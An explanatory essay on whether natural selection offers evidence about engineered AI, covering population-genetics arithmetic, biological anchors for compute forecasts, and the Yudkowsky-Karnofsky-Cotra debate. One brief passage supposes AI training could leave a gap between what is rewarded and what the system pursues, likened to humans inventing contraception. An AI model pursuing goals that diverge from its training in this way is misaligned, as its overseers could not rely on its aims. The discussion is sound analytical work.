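# Does Evolution Tell Us Anything About How AI Will Be Built?

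## Two searches for intelligence, and the question of whether they are linked

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common in a population when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It has acted on animals with nervous systems for about 600 million years and produced the human brain. Engineers are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Natural selection and engineering are both search processes in a broad sense, because they try out designs and keep the better ones.

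People have often used evolution as evidence about when AGI will arrive, how much computation it will take, or how it will behave. Critics reply that evolution and AI research, as searches for intelligence, have too little in common to support such inferences. The two sides disagree about transfer, which means using a fact about evolution as evidence for a claim about engineered AI. They also disagree about the burden of proof, including which side has to give reasons first and what to believe if it gives none.

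### Natural selection as a search

In natural selection, copying errors (mutations) and the reshuffling of parents' genes produce organisms whose genomes differ a little from their parents'. Each organism is tested over its whole life and scored by its number of offspring. Variants that score well become more common, and the survivors' genes are the only record passed to the next generation. If a mutation kills every organism that carries it, the population keeps no record of this, so the same mutation recurs and kills again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list this among the inefficiencies of selection as a way of producing intelligence.

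In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses two standard formulas from population genetics to estimate roughly how fast evolution works. Suppose that carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, in a population of N. The mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it happens. An advantage of 3% is large for a mutation, yet 94 out of 100 such mutations die out by chance. The rest need 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 and 875 to spread through one of 500,000. Population size makes little difference because the time grows only with its logarithm.

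The population also has to wait for the mutation to occur. With a million individuals and one copying error per hundred million bases in each generation, a particular mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations. On those figures, the population waits roughly 1,700 generations for a copy that takes hold, then another 900 for it to spread. At 25 years per generation, one improvement at one place in the genome takes about 65,000 years.

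Selection makes progress because many improvements can spread at the same time, but improvements that depend on each other have to spread one after another. Yudkowsky's example is a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that already have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading through the population is 0.1%. So A has to become common first, which means it has to be useful without B. Complicated organs evolve through a long series of such steps.

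Species also do not inherit adaptations from one another, so better venom in snakes does nothing for foxes. Yudkowsky, in *An Alien God*, points out that there are as many separate "evolutions" as there are breeding populations, and that some work against each other, as when foxes get better at catching rabbits and rabbits get better at escaping.

Evolution is not directed at intelligence, either. Shulman and Bostrom note that bigger brains use more energy and delay maturity, and that an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites.

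### Engineering research as a search

Engineers vary designs on paper or in code, and they can change many parts at once. A programmer can write a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, putting in one part because another will need it later. Engineers also choose the test, so they can aim it at the ability they want, and they may need only a single failure to work out which part to fix. Between trials they keep the winning design, along with notes, explanations, shared code and some memory of what went wrong. They can also study things they did not design, including brains.

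Yudkowsky drew that contrast in 2007, and it holds up well for a programmer writing ordinary software. AI research has since come to rely on a second search that runs inside the first. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values (parameters). A training procedure called gradient descent sets these values automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

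"Engineering research" covers both the people who choose a network's design and gradient descent, the automatic procedure that sets its numerical values. Which of the two should be compared to natural selection is disputed. Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, but mutation is random, whereas each step of gradient descent has a direction and adjusts the whole network. Gradient descent also uses a great deal of experience. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, at about a hundred human lifetimes of reading, counting a lifetime as some 32 years.

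### Solution space, path and endpoint

Two bakers each want to make a good rye loaf. The solution space is the set of all possible designs for the task, here all possible rye recipes, most of which are inedible. One baker starts from a family recipe, changes one quantity a little every day and keeps the change if more loaves sell. The other reads about fermentation, works out what the dough lacks, and changes the flour, water and oven temperature together. The sequence of recipes a baker goes through is that baker's path, and the recipe the baker stops at is the endpoint.

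Suppose the first baker took three years to find a good recipe. We might learn a little from this about how long the second will need. A good recipe exists and patient trial and error can find it, so someone who uses flour and time at least as well should probably not need much longer. But if the second baker wants a different sort of loaf and starts from a recipe the first never came near, we might learn nothing. If the second baker instead buys one of the first baker's loaves and takes it apart to see how it was made, the two will end up making similar bread, but we can't use the three years to estimate how long the copying will take.

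For intelligence, the solution space is the set of all possible intelligent systems. Natural selection can reach only a small region of it, as Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor note in *Stupidity of Evolution*. One reason, shown by the formulas above, is that every step has to be a small change to something that already lives and reproduces. Engineers don't have that restriction, but they have others, such as the chips they can buy and the ideas they have had. The human brain is one point in the space, and nobody knows how far from it the first AGI will be.

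### Where the comparison comes from

Human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has observed, so forecasters have no earlier cases to count and must work from biology instead. A biological anchor is a rough estimate of how much computation AI will need, based on some quantity in biology.

There is also a philosophical argument for the habit. David Chalmers, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, reasons that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution could do it, people probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom note that this leaves open whether the engineers' path will resemble evolution's. They also warn that any species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rare such successes are.

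The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and much-quoted forecast from biology in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec worked from the retina to an estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, and expected strong AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed. Later researchers tried to estimate how much computation it took to find the brain, rather than how much it takes to run one. Yudkowsky remembers a figure from around 2006 of about 10^43 operations for all the brains that came before modern humans. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year.

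According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with an interest in AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft appeared on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. It treats computation as the key bottleneck in AI progress, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, and it uses six anchors. One is the computation done by a human brain from birth to about age 32, roughly 10^24 operations. Another, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. These two anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so a good deal depends on the choice of anchor.

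Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in a dialogue with partly invented speakers, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied on 23 December. In the comments on that reply, Adam Shimi described evolution and human research as two paths through a space, and put the burden of proof on anyone predicting one from the other. Jacob Cannell answered that the burden lies more with those who reject such predictions. Contributors to LessWrong were still arguing over Cotra's report in February 2026.

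### Four things that might be correlated

Two searches are correlated in a given respect if learning how one went should change our expectations about the other. The respect needs to be specified because people in this dispute are often talking about different ones.

The effort a search takes can be measured by the number of trials, the computation or the years needed to reach a working design. The evolution anchor is a claim about this effort. Moravec's figure of 10^13, which people often discuss alongside it, is an estimate of how many calculations a finished brain does each second. That estimate would be the same if evolution had needed ten times as many failed brains to produce a working one.

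A separate question, about design, is whether AGI will work like a brain, with similar parts, a similar size or similar computing needs. Animals have features that few people would expect an engineer to reproduce. The human retina, for example, is built backward, and Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a human engineer would not have built it that way.

Abilities have appeared in a different order in computers than in animals. Animals could see and move about hundreds of millions of years before any of them did arithmetic. Computers did arithmetic from the start, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before machines were much good at recognising everyday objects. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his dialogue, telling an imagined Moravec that if a brain's worth of hardware were nearly enough to get a brain's abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should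 have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. The mismatch is evidence against a shared order. It is weaker evidence about how much computation is needed, since two searches can find abilities in different orders and still use similar amounts in total.

The last respect in which the two searches might be correlated is the character of what they produce, including its goals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of the genes, but most people don't care about copying their genes, and humans invented contraception. Anyone who expects AI training to leave a similar gap between what the training rewards and what the trained system pursues is assuming that the searches are correlated in this respect, but need not assume that they are correlated in the resources they require.

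Two searches can easily agree on one of these and differ on another. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) compares the penguin and the dolphin. Both descend from land animals and became fast swimmers that chase fast prey. But the dolphin drives itself with its tail, like most fast marine hunters, while the penguin in effect flies through the water with its wings. The penguin's ancestors already had wings but had no long, muscular tail to strengthen, because a bird's tail feathers sit on a short stub of bone.

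Someone who knew only the dolphin's history could have correctly predicted that another land animal might become a fast marine hunter, but would have been wrong to predict that it would also have a powerful tail. Natural selection shaped both animals in the same sea, and their different starting points alone were enough to make their designs differ. Engineers differ from evolution in both starting point and method, so if AI resembles evolved intelligence in one respect, there is even less reason to expect a resemblance in others.

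The participants fall into roughly four positions:

- Yudkowsky and Shimi hold that evolution says little about engineered AI, because the two searches work so differently that anyone who wants to transfer a fact must first show a link.
- Karnofsky, who defends Cotra's framework, holds that the cost of evolution is a soft upper bound on the cost to engineers (a figure that the true cost will probably stay below), since people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.
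- Cannell holds that engineers are partly copying what evolution made, so that the endpoints will be related even where the paths are not.
- Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, holds that people have compared evolution with the wrong part of AI development, and that training a network is closer to what a brain learns within one life.

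## The view that evolution says little about engineered AI

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a designer who looks to natural selection for inspiration is like a modern bacterium trying to copy the biochemistry of the first replicator. He argued at first from population genetics, and by 2021 he had turned this into an argument against every forecast of AGI that starts from biology.

### Two genes that depend on each other

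Yudkowsky's clearest illustration is the pair of genes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, where gene B gives a 5% advantage only alongside gene A. When 1% of the population has A, he gives B a 0.1% chance of spreading, based on a rule of thumb that geneticists call Haldane's formula.

The rule can be derived in a few lines. Suppose each carrier of a new gene leaves 1 + s offspring on average, and the actual number varies at random following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent chance events). Let p be the probability that the gene, starting from one carrier, never dies out. It dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring die out, which gives

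1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

If s is small, p is small too, and the right-hand side is roughly 1 − (1 + s)p + (1 + s)²p²/2. Cancelling and dividing by p leaves s ≈ (1 + s)²p/2. Since (1 + s)² is close to 1, p ≈ 2s.

Much of the risk of losing a new gene comes at the start, when only one individual carries it. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of losing it in the first generation at about 37% when its advantage, s, is small. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version of the 2s rule, 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so a species in which a few individuals have most of the young loses even more of its good mutations. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that introduced a single new gene into a population of 250,000, repeated 200,000 times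 for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small but diverged from it as s grew.

B's chance of spreading is 0.1%, twice its average advantage of 0.05%. If everyone already had A, B's average advantage would be the full 5% and its chance of spreading would be about 10%, a hundred times higher than when A is rare.

This calculation assumes that sexual reproduction keeps moving B between bodies with and without A. The answer is about the same without sexual reproduction, because B has a 1% chance of first appearing in a carrier of A and then about a 10% chance of spreading along with A, which again gives 0.1% (ignoring any advantage A gives by itself).

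Natural selection is a little less limited than the example suggests, because a population can sometimes get through a harmful stage to reach a better one, which geneticists call "valley crossing". *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes the basic case, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but harmless together. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models a population that can gain either a mutation that helps immediately or a harmful one that can be followed by a more valuable second mutation. So A does not strictly have to be useful before B appears. But if it isn't, the second mutation has to arise by chance while some carriers of the first are still alive, and the odds get much worse with each further part the mechanism needs.

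If part B needs part A to work, an engineer can build both at the same time. This affects which designs evolution and engineering reach, as well as how fast they reach them. Yudkowsky reports that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel on three known occasions. The two he could name are molecular machines, the motor of the bacterial flagellum and the enzyme ATP synthase. Engineers, by contrast, put wheels on almost all land vehicles.

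One reader of the 2007 post objected that blind trial and error might still be worth using if each trial took few enough resources. Yudkowsky answered that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate mutation and selection, can match people at adjusting a single shape to meet a few dozen criteria, or at writing a few dozen lines of code. He said larger problems have too many possible combinations for these programs to handle.

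Gradient descent doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. It can't plan ahead as a programmer can, but it can develop two interdependent parts together, without one first having to spread through a population. Suppose a network's output depends on the product of two parameters, A and B, so that each is useless while the other is zero. When A is at 1% of its full strength, the push on B is 1% of what it would be if A were at full strength, just as with the genes. But gradient descent pushes on both parameters at once, and every gain in one strengthens the push on the other, so they rise together.

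### Two paths through a space

Shimi's image of two paths, from his comment on Karnofsky's reply, puts Yudkowsky's case in more general terms. On his reading the paths differ fundamentally, partly because people can have an insight and build on it. If they don't even aim at the same parts of the space of possible designs, Shimi wrote, there is no reason to think that measuring the work done on the first will help us understand the second. (Whether dissimilarity is enough to put the burden of proof on the forecaster is a further question.)

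Yudkowsky argues much the same in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. One case can provide a base rate for another only if the two are similar enough, and he thinks people making an AGI and evolution making a brain are "just too dissimilar" for the amount of computing power in one to be evidence about the other.

Different methods don't always produce different results. Suppose two people want the shortest road between two villages, and one drives every road in the county while the other looks at a map. If there is only one short road, both will find it, although the first will have used much more petrol. They will probably choose different roads if there are forty of about the same length.

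So a difference in method is good evidence that the effort will differ. How much evidence it gives about the final design depends on how many good designs there are and which of them each search can reach. The two genes and the wheel show that engineers can reach designs that selection reaches rarely or never, but the first AGI may not be one of those designs. And if selection is as wasteful as Yudkowsky says, we should expect engineers to need fewer trials, which is already something we learn from evolution. To show that we can learn little from evolution, he needs more than the difference in method, and *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* offers three further arguments.

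### Required computation depends on knowledge

The first of these arguments is about what a forecaster would need to know. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available in each year, which people can graph and extend
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms in each year, which is much harder to graph
- how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing

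AGI becomes possible in the first year when the computing power available is at least the amount required. The requirement keeps falling because knowledge mostly accumulates, and the supply of hardware keeps rising, so at some point the supply will meet the requirement. Biology gives us one or two numbers, such as the operations per second in a brain, that stay fixed while the requirement changes.

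Yudkowsky makes the same argument with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't use it to work out when the world would end, because we don't know today's minimum.

Moravec's forecast illustrates the problem. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified in 2008, within about two years of the forecast date. There was still no strong AI, because nobody knew how to turn that much computing power into intelligence.

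Cotra's 2020 report accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that researchers make progress by switching to methods that use computation differently, not by steadily reducing the computation one method needs. He proposed checking the assumption against the past. If it were right, he said, someone using only techniques from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. Likewise, someone with 2006 technology should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

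Researchers have since measured something close to his first case. The big change in language models after 2017 was the transformer, a network design that replaced older ones such as the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which both kinds were trained at various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of computation in use in 2017, it needed an estimated 77 times as much. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed only about sevenfold, which is still well above two for a single invention.

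Yudkowsky was also right that a better algorithm need not reduce the compute required by a fixed factor, since the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But he wasn't right about every algorithm, because in the 2025 experiments the gap between an early transformer and a modern one stayed about the same at every scale, as did the gap between two common versions of gradient descent.

The size of Cotra's error is now fairly clear. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her report, compares her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year with later data from Epoch AI, which put the figure at about 200%, or a tripling. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the computation required by a factor of about 14, and the second by about 59,000. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved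 every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards a transformative system would be slower. According to the review, later work found that the measured rate can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge is important, but counts against his doubt that anyone can measure it. In 2021 he wrote that the necessary graphs were not available, but they now are for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a roughly 20,000-fold gain from algorithms over nine years, which also averages a tripling each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that progress since 2020 has been smooth enough to express as a multiple of computation, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected if AGI took long enough to arrive.

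These graphs show the computation needed to reach a given prediction error, and nobody knows what prediction error corresponds to AGI. So the third factor on Yudkowsky's list is still mostly unknown. His argument defeats any forecast that AGI will arrive when hardware reaches a number taken from biology. It is weaker against a forecast that starts with such a number and lowers it each year at a measured rate, but the forecaster still needs some reason to think the starting number is roughly right.

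### The 20-watt comparison

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that if we can generally expect brains and AGIs to use similar amounts of a resource, that should be as true of electrical power as of computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but this clearly doesn't mean that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once we can supply that much power to a computer.

Yudkowsky also explains why people see that comparing brains and AI by energy use is hopeless, but miss the problem with comparing them by computation. People know roughly how each system uses energy. Neurons use energy from food to pump ions across their membranes, whereas chips switch electric currents on and off. We don't know how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, so the comparison of computation looks better than it is.

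Karnofsky replied that a forecast based on power would interest him under several conditions. There would have to be a sensible way to count only the power that does useful computing. AI would have to get steadily better as it used more of that power. Its consumption would have to be only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, just as AI was starting to succeed at vision and speech recognition, abilities that probably mattered a great deal in evolution and that people have not found ways to specify by hand. AI should also have seemed roughly insect-like when it used about as much power as an insect. Finally, there would have to be no better quantity to base the forecast on.

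Electrical power fails this test because desktop computers were drawing more than 20 watts decades ago, so the timing is wrong. Computation is also a better quantity to use, because, as Karnofsky points out, extra power would be useful mainly for doing extra computation.

Computation does better, though not on every condition, and it does best on the link with performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that prediction error falls along a regular curve as training computation rises, for both the older networks and transformers. The timing also fits. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations, only one order of magnitude below Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and vision and speech recognition had started to work well in the preceding decade.

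The link with performance is fairly recent, however. Yudkowsky describes how the winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. Today a team with that much computing power would probably train one larger model, but in 2007 there was no standard way to turn far more computation into better answers. So Karnofsky's conditions did not hold for computation when Moravec wrote in 1988, but most of them did by 2020. The 20-watt argument is therefore a better reply to Moravec than to Cotra.

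Two of the conditions remain doubtful. Useful operations are reasonably easy to count in a computer but not in a brain. Moravec estimated 10^13 operations per second for the brain, while Ray Kurzweil, another forecaster, estimated 2 × 10^16, which is 2,000 times as many. Even Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec admits that slow changes inside neurons might matter and that he left them out. The claim about insects is also hard to check, because Karnofsky's reply gives no measurements for it.

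The condition about a better quantity causes a different problem. "Effective compute", which is computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithm, tracks AI progress more closely than raw computation does, because algorithms have been improving about as fast as the supply of computing power. But we can't use it to compare AI with biology, because no one knows how good the brain's algorithms are.

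Karnofsky adds that there is more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using power. That is plausible, but it is an intuition about how good people are at software, and Yudkowsky has a different one. The 20-watt argument shows that we can't justify a forecast just by pointing to a resource that both a brain and an AGI use, though some resources could still be better guides than electricity.

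### Two unknown quantities

Yudkowsky's third argument is that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". We don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will use it, and our ignorance of both is no reason to expect them to match.

He adds that we can predict how our opinion would change if we learned more. Someone who knew the machinery of both would see enormous differences and give up the comparison, as we do with electricity. If we can already predict this, we should give up the comparison now.

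He is right that ignorance can't create a correlation, but it can't rule one out either. Suppose two students sat the same exam, and we don't know how either of them studied. If we hear that the first found it very hard, we should think it more likely that the second did too, because part of the difficulty comes from the exam.

Suppose the computation a search or a system needs, measured in orders of magnitude, is the sum of a part that depends on the task and a part that depends on the method. Brains and AGI share the task part, but their method parts vary independently. The correlation between their totals is then the task part's share of the total variance. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation is one half. If the method part's standard deviation is three times the task part's, the correlation is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, and learning the biological figure should hardly change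 our estimate for AGI.

Put this way, the view that evolution is weak evidence about engineered AI amounts to a claim that method matters far more than task. There is some support for this. Yudkowsky credits the move from evolutionary search to gradient descent with saving ten orders of magnitude, and on most of the estimates above, the transformer alone saved another one or two. But even a small correlation is some evidence. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain performs only a million useful operations per second, which a cheap home computer could manage in the 1980s. Most people would rightly become much more confident that a cheap AGI is possible, even if they had no idea how to build one.

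Yudkowsky himself reasons from the brain to AGI in the same dialogue. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, and under neuroscience's "100-step rule", anything the brain does as quickly as perceiving an object has to fit into about 100 steps in sequence. Computer chips can perform around a billion steps in sequence every second. A fast serial machine can do the work of many slow parallel parts without extra operations, whereas the reverse is not generally true. He concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as ours with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. (He also argues that the brain wastes energy, which is more disputed.)

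That conclusion depends on knowing how the brain works and how it differs from a chip. It is about what is possible in principle, which Yudkowsky separates from what the first successful team will need. A team with poor knowledge might use much more computation than a brain does, or it might use less, and he says he can't tell which is more likely. He can therefore be confident about the minimum and still refuse to give a date without contradicting himself.

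### Why the evolutionary estimate was "predictably" too high

There is more tension in what Yudkowsky says about how much computation evolution used. He calls the 2006 figure of 10^43 operations irrelevant, but he also says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that it was "predictably, a directional overestimate", and that he could see this at the time without knowing that gradient descent was coming.

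Calling 10^43 too high is a claim about how much computation AGI needs, and it relies on two facts about evolution. Evolution succeeded, so a search of roughly that size can find general intelligence. It also searched with no understanding of what it was doing, so people who understand anything at all should need less computation. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he remarks that the main attraction of copying evolution is that it requires no idea of how to design a mind.

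Yudkowsky's imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about Cotra's median date of 2050. If her estimate is predictably too late, the opponent says, then it is a soft upper bound, which is informative. If it isn't even a soft upper bound, because her method might fail however much is spent on it, then Yudkowsky can't also say that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims. He says that Cotra's method, taken on its own terms, gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that he expects AGI sooner because of his own view of AI.

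That answer deals with Cotra's date, because his reasons for expecting AGI sooner no longer depend on her calculation. He also doubted that the kind of network she assumed would work at any size, and guessed that GPT-style models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. But the answer doesn't deal with the estimate of 10^43 operations. He calls that estimate "too high" because of how engineers compare with natural selection, so his objection still depends on evolution.

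Later in the dialogue he even suggests a way to use the evolutionary figure. People in 1960 knew so little about minds that, given an unlimited computer, their quickest route to AGI might have been a giant evolutionary tournament between programs, requiring about 10^43 operations. As knowledge grows, the computation needed falls from that figure towards the amount needed to run a single brain. He calls these figures "two bad anchors" and offers them mainly to people who insist on reasoning from biology. He himself prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

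Shimi concedes something similar. He thinks Yudkowsky would agree that the computation needed to simulate evolution in enough detail is an upper limit on what human researchers need to build AGI. His objection is that this limit is too high, and the necessary level of detail too uncertain, to help predict when AGI will arrive. This position is narrower than saying that evolution tells us nothing, because it accepts the upper limit.

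## The view that evolution's cost limits the cost to engineers

Engineers with enough computing power could, if they had no better idea, imitate natural selection by simulating animals that compete and breed until intelligence evolves. They can also use any cleverer method they know, and having more methods to choose from can't make the cheapest one more expensive. The cost of rerunning evolution is therefore an upper limit on what AGI should cost them, even if they build it in a way that evolution never came near.

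Karnofsky argues that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Shimi objected that evolution's search and the engineers' search are too different. Karnofsky answered that a difference in method doesn't refute the guess that engineers will need no more computation than evolution did. That seems right, provided that rerunning evolution with the estimated amount of computation would succeed. It might not, because the estimate might leave out something that nature supplied, or because evolution might have been lucky.

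### Two arguments from evolution's success

Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give us similar confidence that we can build AI "in short order". The comparison is better evidence that AI is possible than that it is near, since people watched birds long before anyone built an aeroplane.

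David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution could do this, people probably can too before long. Few people in this dispute would deny the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two reasons someone might believe the second premise.

Shulman and Bostrom call one such argument the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't be very hard for evolution. It therefore isn't extremely hard for engineers either, and they will probably manage it before too long. The step from evolution to engineers assumes some optimism about how good researchers are at solving problems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism needs support from something other than evolution. They add that if we were optimistic enough, we wouldn't need the evidence from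 evolution at all, because we would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind selection could not.

Some problems are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples. So evolution's success is most informative to someone who thinks engineers are better than selection at solving problems, but isn't confident that they can solve every problem they attempt.

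The other reason is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which assumes very little about how clever engineers are. Its distinctive premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, all the natural selection that led to humans. Anyone can roughly test this premise with arithmetic.

Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. This is not obvious, because Earth could be the one planet among a great many where intelligence evolved.

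### The price of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom begin their calculation with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. They leave out earlier evolution because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get energy, though developing that chemistry may have been a large part of the evolutionary process. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because testing a design for a brain means running the brain.

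Insects dominate the neuron count. There are about 10^19 of them, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they have 10^24 in total. This estimate is generous, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to cover every other animal, which gives 10^25. Before farming, all the humans alive had fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than a ten-millionth of that total.

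To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. This is as much work as simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The price then depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs:

| Type of simulation | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the whole rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
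| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times smaller than the lowest figure their inputs allow. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation about every 17 minutes. Their least demanding models need two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple neuron. Perhaps they divided one operation per second by a thousand when they should have divided a thousand operations per second, but they don't show the working.

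The correction supports their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers became ten times faster about every 6.7 years. They say that a century of this progress would not close the gap, but it would add fifteen orders of magnitude, just enough to reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by cutting out evolution's waste, for example by selecting only for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. With a reduction of 25 orders, the least demanding rerun of evolution would need only 10^9 operations per second, which a phone can manage, but with a reduction of 5 the rerun would remain far out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction is large enough for the argument from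 evolutionary algorithms to succeed, and rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't require a numerical estimate.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In her 2020 report, Cotra estimates the total number of operations performed over the same history. She multiplies about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared by an average of 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 operations per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 operations.

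The figure of 10^4 is her assumption for a nematode, a tiny worm, so in effect she treats our average ancestor as one. This is more reasonable than it sounds. On her figures, the seven billion people alive today do about as much computing as all the world's nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history there were no people and probably about as many worms as there are now.

Astral Codex Ten's figures for the anchor differ from hers, at 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per second, but they multiply to the same total. A figure of 10^45 also appears in discussions of the anchor, but it comes from a separate calculation by Ege Erdil, who starts from energy instead of neurons.

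*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* outlines this approach, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) covers it in detail. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the Earth's yearly energy budget by that minimum gives about 10^47 erasures a year, on the most favourable assumptions. Erdil then reduces this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because one operation needs many erasures, real systems use far more energy than the minimum, the Earth is warmer than the calculation first assumes, and most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution. That leaves 10^36 operations a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

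Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency that living things achieve. They get 6 × 10^40 operations using the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's. Both are a little below Cotra's figure.

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower end is also close to hers. A computer doing 10^34 operations per second for a year does about 3 × 10^41 in total. The published figure of 10^31 per second would make the two estimates seem to differ by a factor of more than 300. The agreement is only modest support for 10^41, though, because it depends on choosing the way of simulating a neuron that takes the least computation. The most detailed way would take ten orders of magnitude more.

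### The world outside the brain

These neuron counts leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that we can't work out how a neuron behaves without working out what it is responding to. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. Evolution took place in the physical world, so the animals' surroundings didn't have to be computed.

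How much this adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere mentions the video game Minecraft as an example that needs little computation and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as one that needs more. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running either one's hardware for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 operations. Even the larger figure is four trillionths of Cotra's total.

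At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that her bound may be vastly too low. In Ahuja and Schmidt's reconstruction, the calculation allows one operation per second for every atom in 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to account for other life and the environment, and reaches 10^60 operations. They think that one operation per atom is far too few and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

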